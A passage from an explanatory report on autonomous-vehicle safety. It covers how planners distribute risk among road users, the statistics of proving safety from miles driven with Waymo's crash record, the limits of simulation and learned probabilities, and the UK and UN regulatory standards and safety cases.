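The third row goes against moving out because a head-on crash is worse than knocking a cyclist down, and this version of protecting the worst-off leaves out how unlikely that crash is. Comparing risks instead seems to favour moving out, since the highest risk in the example is the cyclist's 4 from a close pass. Two planners could therefore both be described as protecting the worst-off and still pass the cyclist differently.

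The outcome also depends on the weights. If the planner weighs only average risk and equality, it passes close when average risk has more than four times the weight of equality, and moves out otherwise. A ceiling of 3.5 would rule out the close pass whatever the weights. A ceiling of 2.5 would rule out both manoeuvres, so the car would stay behind the cyclist.

Geisslinger and colleagues add a principle of responsibility, under which the planner gives less weight to a person's risk if that person helped to create it. It always slightly discounts the risk to people in motor vehicles, because these vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. In the example, moving out would have the lower total if the planner discounted the risks to the passenger and the oncoming driver by more than 25%.

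Geisslinger and colleagues also give less weight to the safety of people who break traffic rules, which is harder to defend. The nine-year-old in Santa Monica ran out from between stopped cars. A planner programmed on the assumption that pedestrians wait for a gap would treat her as partly responsible and give her safety less weight. A ban on weighing people by age might even prevent it from making an exception because she was a child. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life. They never reduce the weight to zero, but they leave the size of the reduction for later research.

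### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. One of the other planners was "selfish" and minimised only the risk to the driverless car, while the other, a standard planner, ignored risk. Their own planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

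Most of the risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that took risk into account did better than the standard one. The new planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, while the risk to the car itself stayed similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the people in the car, because they get hurt more badly in a collision.

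This suggests that protecting people outside the car may add little risk for its passengers. The evidence is limited because the experiment scored the planners with the same kind of risk estimate that the new planner was built to reduce. The simulated collisions are a more independent test, and the new planner's advantage was smaller there. Total harm to people outside the car was about the same as with the selfish planner. There were few collisions, so this doesn't show that the new planner fails.

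The risk estimates also allow only for uncertainty about where others will go. They assume that the car has seen everyone and measured their positions correctly, so they would not have helped Herzberg or the girl in Santa Monica. If the estimates are wrong, a distribution of risk based on them may be unfair.

### Who should choose the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights or a particular ceiling. They want all road users to agree on them, and suggest that countries, or even individuals, might want different settings. Letting passengers choose the settings would be a mistake, because the choice also affects people who aren't the manufacturer's customers. In the cyclist example, passing close halves the passenger's risk but quadruples the cyclist's. Geisslinger and colleagues themselves warn that passengers have an incentive to pick cars that protect them whatever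 the risk to others, and that manufacturers have an incentive to sell such cars.

A public body could set the limits instead, as public bodies already do less directly through speed limits and minimum distances. The careful-driver standard in traffic law helps rule out reckless passes, but careful drivers differ in how much room they leave, and several distances may be acceptable.

Surveys could inform the decision if researchers asked about the choices that cars really make, rather than whether to kill a child or a pensioner. For example, they could ask a representative sample whether they would rather accept four injured cyclists and one injured passenger a year, or one injured cyclist, two injured passengers and three injured oncoming drivers. They should survey people who mostly cycle and people who mostly drive separately, since the two groups face different risks.

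Researchers have recently also been looking for standards other than a sum of risks. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on philosophical work about meaningful human control and proposes judging a car's path by how well it fits human reasons. A cyclist may want more room because of fear as well as the chance of injury, but fear has no weight in the table above.

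A regulator can check whether a company's cars meet whatever standard it chooses without access to the company's model weights. It could require records of how fast the fleet's cars pass cyclists, how much room they leave, and how close they come to oncoming traffic when they move out. If the cars regularly squeeze past cyclists to stay clear of the other lane, the records will show it long before there are enough injuries to reveal the pattern.

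## What miles driven can show: Waymo's crash record

Most public claims about the safety of driverless cars rest on crashes per mile. This rate reflects every decision the cars made, including those in situations nobody thought to test. But the worst outcomes are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous number of miles.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If cars drive *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. At a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without such a crash is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. The same rule gave the figure of 3,000 work zones that Waymo's cars would have to handle without a mistake.

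*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

A fleet that has some deaths needs much longer. The table gives their estimates for deaths and reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common. The last column shows how long it would take to drive the distances for deaths at 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo gave in an earlier safety update.

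| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Time for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 16 months |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 42 years |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 53 years |

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 99. A count of 99 commonly varies by 10 in either direction by chance, so a gap of 25 is barely large enough to be convincing. There is a four-in-five chance of proving that such a fleet is safer after 11 billion miles, and an even chance after 5 billion. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or about 1,000 years at Waymo's pace.

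Large improvements are much easier to prove. If a fleet's true death rate per mile were 80% below the 2013 rate, about 580 million miles of driving would give a better than four-in-five chance of showing that the fleet beat that rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but with thousands of cars and mostly while running a public taxi service, so most of the evidence came too late to help justify the cars' release.

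### Starting again after every update

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye set a harder target in 2017. They put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be 1,000 times safer. That means one death per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Even 30 billion miles without a death would be too few for 95% confidence, because a fleet that only just met the target would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The fleet would need to drive 90 billion miles without a death, according to the 3/*n* rule.

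Mobileye chose the thousandfold target itself, inspired by the reliability of airbags and aircraft, and was also promoting RSS as an alternative to counting miles. Its second objection is stronger and doesn't depend on the target. If a developer changes one line of the planning software, nobody can be sure that the old miles still apply, so the count has to start again.

The statistical version of this objection is that the calculation assumes a fixed system used in a fixed way. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, from a mailing list on system safety, pointing out that RAND's argument depends on this assumption. The concern is practical, because Waymo's figures combine all its software releases, including one that introduced the school-bus fault.

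How many miles it takes to judge a software release depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles from April through June 2026. At the human rates Waymo uses for comparison, that distance would produce about 11 crashes with serious injuries and 190 with any injury. A release with only those miles and five or fewer serious-injury crashes would already look better than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, the same distance would produce less than one death, so three months of driving can't show whether an update has made deaths more common.

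### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes on those miles, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
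|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals in charts. The intervals in the table were calculated separately, using Waymo's crash counts. They account for chance in those counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

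The 95% reduction means Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo's reported reduction rose from 92% at the end of 2025 to 94% in March 2026 (Waymo (2026)) and 95% in June, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

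The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into 11 types.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers overall. When the comparison included only people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

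### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and miles driven from state records for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A fleet's crash rate is like the second figure, because it counts only the fleet's own miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

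Waymo's adjustment for injury crashes that people never report to the police is less certain. Following a national estimate, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo used the adjusted benchmark when it announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The unadjusted benchmark gives about 510 fewer injury crashes, so 841 is an estimate and not a minimum.

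The human benchmark also varies far more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mostly because the human rates differ. If Phoenix's low human rate applied everywhere, Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 66%.

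Some differences remain uncorrected. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the records of human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer, but beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful, competent person. Nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated and compared with Waymo's.

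### What outsiders have found

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers in the same areas and years. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's headline figures, but the comparison includes milder crashes, for which Waymo's own first study also found a smaller reduction.

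American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA. Jang's own study compared the mix of crash types in those reports with the mix in a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024, which requires no mileage data. Crashes in which a turning car crosses another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front, whereas human drivers are hit as often as they hit someone else.

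A language model sorted most of the reports, which the companies had written. Jang checked 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. The model classified only seven of them that way, because it tended to follow the company's account. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

Jang also measured the effect of empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven ones and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied. If we raise Waymo's injury count by the ratio of 44 to 28, the reduction in injuries falls from 82% to about 72%. If we also drop the correction for unreported injuries, it falls to about 59%. This is a rough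 test, since occupied cars may drive on different roads and at different times, but it suggests that the reduction is real even on unfavourable assumptions. Airbags can go off in empty cars too, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%.

Other critics point to harm that crash statistics leave out. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark covers the same areas, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result applies only to roads like those.

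Outsiders can learn much less about other companies' safety. Tesla and Zoox also have to report their driverless cars' crashes in the United States, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which Jang notes only a few operators publish. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, all the companies other than Waymo had just 121 driverless crashes combined, too few for firm conclusions about any of them. Tesla's much higher crash counts are for driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes them more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The American reporting order doesn't cover Chinese operators' driving in China, so it provides no comparable record for those fleets.

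### What the record says about deaths

Waymo includes deaths among serious crashes and doesn't report them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. By the 3/*n* rule, even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as RAND's figure for human drivers. One death would raise the limit to 1.7, and two to 2.3.

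The national rate isn't quite the right comparison either. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, but it includes freeways and country roads. It also counts a death once even if two vehicles were involved, while a fleet's rate has to include every fatal crash involving any of its cars. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes and says it will use the benchmark when its cars have driven enough miles.

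Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since similar crashes cause both. But a fleet could have few serious crashes and still have an unusual fault that is often fatal.

### A good average and a repeated mistake

Waymo argues on its data page that its cars drive so many miles that they constantly meet difficult situations, and that its crash rate would not be so low if they couldn't handle many of them. This is convincing for common situations, such as pedestrians stepping into the road or drivers running red lights, because cars that handled either badly would soon have a poor crash record.

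The argument fails for rare situations. Suppose one kind of road layout comes up once every 100,000 miles, the cars make the wrong decision every time, and one such mistake in 1,000 injures somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would make about 2,700 wrong decisions and have about three extra injury crashes. Waymo's total would be 186 instead of 183, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

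Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes while their average record was this good. Few of those mistakes could have affected the figures, because the figures count only crashes and exclude freeways.

A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi should still go by the average, because it includes the harm from rare mistakes. A regulator has more reason to look at the mistakes, because every car with the same software is likely to repeat them, and they may become more common when the company expands. If the layout in the example were ten times as common in a new city, the fault would cause ten times as many injuries per mile there.

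Counting mistakes per encounter would reveal the problem. But showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 correct responses. At one encounter every 100,000 miles, that would require 300 million miles of driving, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Test drivers can seek out the situation only if somebody knows to look for it.

### Why learned probabilities fail for very rare events

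A planner could try to allow for rare events by learning their probabilities from recorded traffic. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) tested whether the usual models could do this. The models predict a region that another car will stay inside with probability 1 − δ, where δ is small. Avoiding that region is supposed to keep the driverless car safe with the same probability.

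For a car that plans ten seconds ahead, a δ of one in 1,000 allows a failure about every three hours. Most published methods did not go below that δ. Cheng and colleagues argued that cars need a δ of about one in 100 million, which allows one failure in 32 years of non-stop driving.

The researchers used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. For each ten-second stretch of a car's driving, they collected other stretches that had begun almost identically in similar traffic, and fitted a model to them. They then counted how often the real car left the predicted region within two seconds, because a planner would have updated its prediction by then. They made the test easy by giving the models the lane each car was heading for.

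Models based on the normal distribution, or bell curve, worked down to a δ of about one in 100. Below that they were badly wrong, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that cars in a lane typically drift sideways by about 20 centimetres in two seconds. A normal curve then gives a drift of one metre a probability of about one in 1.7 million. If one driver in 10,000 suddenly swerves that far, the real probability is at least 170 times higher. Widening the region to include such drivers would make it cover the neighbouring lanes, so nobody could drive alongside.

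Cheng and colleagues also tried a method that assumes no particular curve and draws the smallest region containing the required share of recorded paths. To stay accurate, it needed about ten times as many recordings for an event ten times as rare. If that trend held, a one-in-100-million event would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

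This 2021 result comes from motorways, and the final figure extends a trend far beyond the data. Networks that forecast traffic have improved since then, but Cheng and colleagues had already separated the forecast of what a driver will probably do from the estimate of how often drivers do something else. A better forecast doesn't by itself correct that estimate. Developers of a newer model would have to show that its very small probabilities are calibrated for each kind of situation in which the car relies on them.

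A car can have a good crash record without such accurate probabilities. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles contain about 3.9 billion ten-second stretches, and only about one in 21 million of them included an injury crash. Most unexpected moves by other drivers hurt nobody, because somebody brakes or there is enough room. The crash record depends on both how often such moves happen and how often they lead to injury, while the predicted region concerns only how often they happen.

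Cheng and colleagues accept that independent sensors can make up for each other's errors, as Mobileye had argued, but two forecasts of the same driver are unlikely to be independent. They suggest replacing some of the probabilities with rules that people can be expected to follow, such as not slowing down to let another car merge and then speeding up to hit it. The resulting guarantee would be conditional, like RSS's.

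### Simulated miles

Computers can simulate billions of miles when real driving takes too long. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates a crash rate from simulated everyday traffic. In about 6,000 test runs, the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles. The human rate used for comparison was once every 540,000 miles, so the planner crashed about 2,000 times as often. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

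The simulated drivers' behavior may cause some of those crashes. One could check this by putting a system with a known crash rate, such as Waymo's, into the simulated traffic and seeing whether it crashed at the same rate there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that even a simulator that matches reality perfectly for one planner can fail for the next. Suppose the new planner occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the resulting crashes won't happen in the simulation. They conclude that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the planner safe.

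They are right about crash rates, but a simulator can find faults without copying the road perfectly. If the car hits a simulated pedestrian, engineers can repeat the scene on a test track with a dummy, as Fremont and colleagues did. A million simulated successes, however, may only mean that the simulation left out what makes real driving difficult.

Engineers usually simulate rare scenes more often than they occur, so they have to make the same correction as when they add hidden people to a planner's samples. If a child runs out in one simulated pass in ten, but is assumed to do so in one real pass in 10,000, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of a collision. The assumed frequency has to come from real data. If the true frequency is one in 2,000, the estimated risk will be a fifth of the true value, however many passes the computer runs.

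Generative world models, networks that produce the images and other sensor data a car would receive in an invented scene, make it much easier to stage such events. An engineer can ask for a flooded street or a fallen tree without having recorded one. However, a scene can look realistic and still affect the car's perception differently than a real one would. Engineers can check for this by recreating real drives with the model and seeing whether the car's perception makes the same mistakes in both versions, but they can't do this for a scene that nobody has recorded. The model also learned how people behave from recorded traffic, so the limit that Cheng and colleagues found applies to it as well. It can produce a swerving driver on request, but that doesn't establish how often drivers swerve.

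Another approach starts from real crashes, such as the fatal ones in Chandler that Waymo's researchers reconstructed. This gives the scenes a firm basis. But human drivers got into all of these crashes, so they can't include the kinds that only a driverless car would cause, such as the Cruise pullover.

### Scenario tests and near misses

A regulator could instead test every car on a fixed set of difficult scenes. By the 3/*n* rule, passing 300 of them without a mistake shows a failure rate below 1%, but only for scenes drawn the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may tune their software to the test. Keeping the scenes secret and changing them regularly would help with that, but the test would still miss situations its writers had not imagined.

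Near misses offer more data because they are much more common than crashes. Companies testing with a person at the wheel often count disengagements, which are the times that person takes over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep this number low by testing on quiet roads. They also object that near misses may relate to crashes differently in rare, difficult cases.

Waymo's own figures show that a common event can be a poor guide to a rarer one. About 5.7% of injury crashes in the human benchmark are serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but about three were, so the estimate was roughly three times too high. For a fleet that had few minor collisions but hit people at high speed, the same method would give too low an estimate, and the error would show only in the count of serious crashes.

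## What the law asks for: Britain's standard and the UN regulation

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a driverless car on the road long before it has driven enough miles to prove much about its rate of fatal crashes. Britain and the United Nations ask the maker for evidence that the car is at least as safe as a careful, competent driver, but not for a guarantee that it will make the best decision.

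### Careful drivers and average drivers

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the UK government to write a statement of safety principles for judging driverless cars. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The average driver is a lower standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers cover 80% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while everybody else has six. The average is two. A driverless car with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would have 25% fewer than the average driver but 50% more than the careful ones.

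Nobody has the mileage records to do this calculation with real figures. In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes to look at how the car behaves instead. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law (including temporary restrictions at roadworks), predicting hazards as well as responding to them, following instructions from the emergency services, and recognising the car's own limits. The draft says any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Like Germany's law, it also addresses how risk is shared, and it says no group of road users should face a disproportionate increase.

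The principle about predicting hazards would matter outside a school. It covers how fast a car approaches a queue of stopped vehicles. Waymo's older reference driver copied that speed from the car under test.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, but decided that early fleets would be too small to test it. RAND's American figures support this. A hundred cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 13 months without a reported injury to show that they injure people no more often than human drivers do, and 75 years without a death to show the same for deaths.

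Some people wanted a stricter standard, arguing that a machine that never gets tired ought to drive better than even a careful person. The government answered that nobody has defined such a standard, and that going beyond the UN standard would delay cars that could prevent injuries. That is a fair reason for starting with the current standard. Ministers can revise the statement, so they could raise the standard once somebody has worked out how to measure a higher one.

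### What the British Act allows, and when

An authorisation under the Act covers particular places and circumstances. A car might be authorised for motorways in dry weather but not for city streets. One company is responsible for keeping each authorised car safe and legal. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, even if nobody is hurt, the transport secretary can fine the company, order it to make changes, or restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

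This is stricter than the safety standard in one respect, because a single illegal manoeuvre can trigger the power to suspend. "As safe as careful and competent drivers" describes a level of safety, which a fleet can reach while making some bad decisions. But the Act doesn't require perfection, since a car qualifies as driving legally if its risk of committing an offence is "acceptably low".

The Act also makes it a crime to give the government false or misleading information about safety, or to withhold information that a company has to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. This rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

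Almost none of this had practical effect by December 2026. The official text, updated to 12 June, marks the whole authorisation scheme as not yet in force. The transport secretary can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of parliamentary correspondence gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. Until then, companies can test on British roads through trials and pilots.

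### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards took part, and every party that took part voted in favour.

In December 2026 the rules were still not in force. The United Nations (2026) had notified the parties on 30 July that the draft, now called UN Regulation No. 185, would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. Blocking it would take at least 13 objections by about 30 January 2027, which looked unlikely after a unanimous vote.

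According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and the British consultation paper, the maker has to provide:

- an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and dealing with dangers throughout the life of the product;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough for its stated use;
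- tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, with evidence that the test methods are credible;
- monitoring and reports once the cars are on the road, and a recorder in each car.

Few of these requirements have a pass mark. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

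A car approved in one country under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. But each country still decides whether cars may drive themselves on its roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The federal position in the United States

The United States voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't oblige countries to accept one another's approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the rules, or to explain in writing why it can't.

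For now, American makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. In July 2026 the agency began updating its voluntary guidance and invited comments for a year. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash, which cover much of what went wrong for Waymo and Cruise. NHTSA also wants to keep crash reports compulsory for another three years, with lighter requirements. States can be much stricter. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

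### Following one claim down to its evidence

To build a safety case, a developer starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 as a guide to doing this for autonomous products. The standard lists topics a safety case has to cover and mistakes to avoid, and requires independent assessment, but leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the developer.

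In an invented example, a developer claims that its car responds properly to stopped school buses. "Properly" is too vague to check, so the developer promises that the car will stop for a bus with active signals, and stay stopped until the signals are off, with at most one failure in 10,000 encounters. The car can fail in three ways, and the developer sets a limit on how often each may happen.

| Supporting claim | Failures allowed per 100,000 encounters | Evidence | A possible attack |
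|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | 4 | 75,000 recorded encounters without a miss | Only 750 show the bus from a side street |
| Once stopped, the planner doesn't move off too soon | 4 | 75,000 simulated stops without a mistake | The software has changed since the tests |
| A remote helper doesn't wrongly send the car on | 2 | Helpers' error rate, and how often cars ask | The test recordings were too easy |

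The allowances add up to 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000.

To check the claim about remote helpers, suppose cars ask for help at one bus in 50, or 2,000 times in 100,000 encounters. Helpers can give a dangerous answer at most twice, so their error rate has to stay below one in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, they could show this with 95% confidence by reviewing 3,000 recordings of active signals without a mistake, which would take about 17 hours at 20 seconds each.

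A reviewer should then ask where the recordings came from. Cars send helpers questions about buses that their own software has trouble interpreting, perhaps because of glare or a blocked view. If most of the 3,000 recordings show a bus in clear daylight, the helpers' perfect score is weak evidence of how accurately they will answer those questions. The developer could collect harder recordings, or it could change the design so that a helper's "No" can't release the car while the car's own sensors still suggest that the signals may be active. The second option is better because the claim would then depend much less on the helpers' accuracy. The developer would need to add a claim that a car which misreads the signals won't block the road indefinitely.

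Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the argument a defeater. The side-street recordings in the table are one. With no misses in 750 encounters, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate from that angle is below one in 250. The angle matters because a Waymo car approached the bus in Atlanta from a side street. Another is purely statistical. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the three claims, it may be only 85% confident that all three are true.

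Real incidents are the most direct way to challenge a claimed failure rate. If Waymo's cars failed once in every 10,000 encounters with loading buses, they would have had to meet about 190,000 of them to produce the 19 violations in Austin. The burden of proof would be on Waymo, which could answer by publishing the number of encounters.

UL 4600 calls for developers to link their claims to measurements from the road, so that they notice when a claim stops being true. In the school-bus example, one such measurement could be the number of times a car moves while a stop arm is out. Waymo's August 2025 update shows why developers need these measurements, because evidence gathered with the old version could no longer show that a stopped car would stay stopped.

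### Reasonable risk and unlisted dangers

The UN rules require a car to pose no unreasonable risk, which engineers often phrase as "absence of unreasonable risk". The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Whether a risk is unreasonable is a judgement about what people should have to tolerate, so measurement alone cannot determine it.

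Suppose two kinds of collision each injure one child per billion miles. In the first, a child runs out too close for any car to stop. In the second, the car drives past a school bus's stop arm when it could have waited. Most people would accept the first risk but not the second. A fleet that prevents many injuries overall can therefore still pose an unreasonable risk in one situation. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* similarly considers legal, regulatory and ethical issues in judging when a car is safe enough.

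ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies the idea to dangers that arise when nothing has broken, as in Tempe. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. An ordinary loading bus that the car handles well is known and not hazardous. A bus seen from a side street is known and hazardous if tests show that the car may drive on. The combination of Waymo's August 2025 update and a stopped bus was hazardous, and it was unknown until somebody discovered it. The fourth category is unknown scenarios that the car would handle well.

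Developers can redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with known hazards. They have to look for unknown hazards through varied tests and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Engineers can estimate how often unknown kinds of surprise will turn up, even though they can't list them. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and meets 40 kinds of surprise, 12 of them only once. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking gives an estimate for the next 10 million miles: the fleet will meet about 12 surprises of kinds it didn't meet in the first 10 million. At 4 million miles a week, that is about five a week. Correcting how the cars handle all 40 known kinds doesn't lower this figure. The estimate assumes that the roads stay much the same and that engineers notice every surprise, so it is of little use for a new city.

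### The case against these standards

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objects that comparing a car with a hypothetical careful driver isn't enough without objective criteria. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each maker explain how it applies the idea and would not favour any one method.

The choice of method can decide the result. In Santa Monica, Waymo's car looks better than a careful human who approached at 17 mph, but worse than one who approached at 12 mph. A company that can choose which careful driver its car is compared with has an obvious reason to choose the faster one.

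Defenders of the standard can point out that examiners already judge human drivers without a numerical target. Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing them with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. Both tests are useful and much more definite than the phrase "careful and competent". But when a person stops for a red light during a 40-minute test, the examiner can assume that they will also understand a police officer's raised hand. Nobody can assume that about software, so a driverless car needs a much longer test that includes unusual situations.

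The maker also writes its own safety case. It picks the claims, gathers most of the evidence and knows the system far better than any regulator. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The UN rules partly address this by providing for authorities to examine the safety case and the company's procedures, and possibly to run their own tests. Britain's criminal penalties discourage lying, but they can't reveal a mistake that the company hasn't noticed. For example, Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall, which could happen without the company misleading anyone.

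Review is harder still for end-to-end systems. Japan pointed out in October 2026 that it is difficult to see how a single network reaches a decision, or to find the cause after an accident. In the school-bus example, the claims about recognising the bus and staying stopped would become a single claim, and the developer would have to test the whole response at once. A British paper from September, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies another problem: some of the regulation's requirements have no matching way to assess them. Working groups have started on both problems, but the first approvals may come before they finish.

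The objection about unknown situations is the hardest to answer, because no review can check a response to something that nobody has thought of. The best reply is that the rules continue to apply after approval. The motoring federation FIA says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. How much this helps depends on the quality of the reporting, and the first people to meet an unknown hazard may still get hurt.

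### Duties that matter when the car is in doubt

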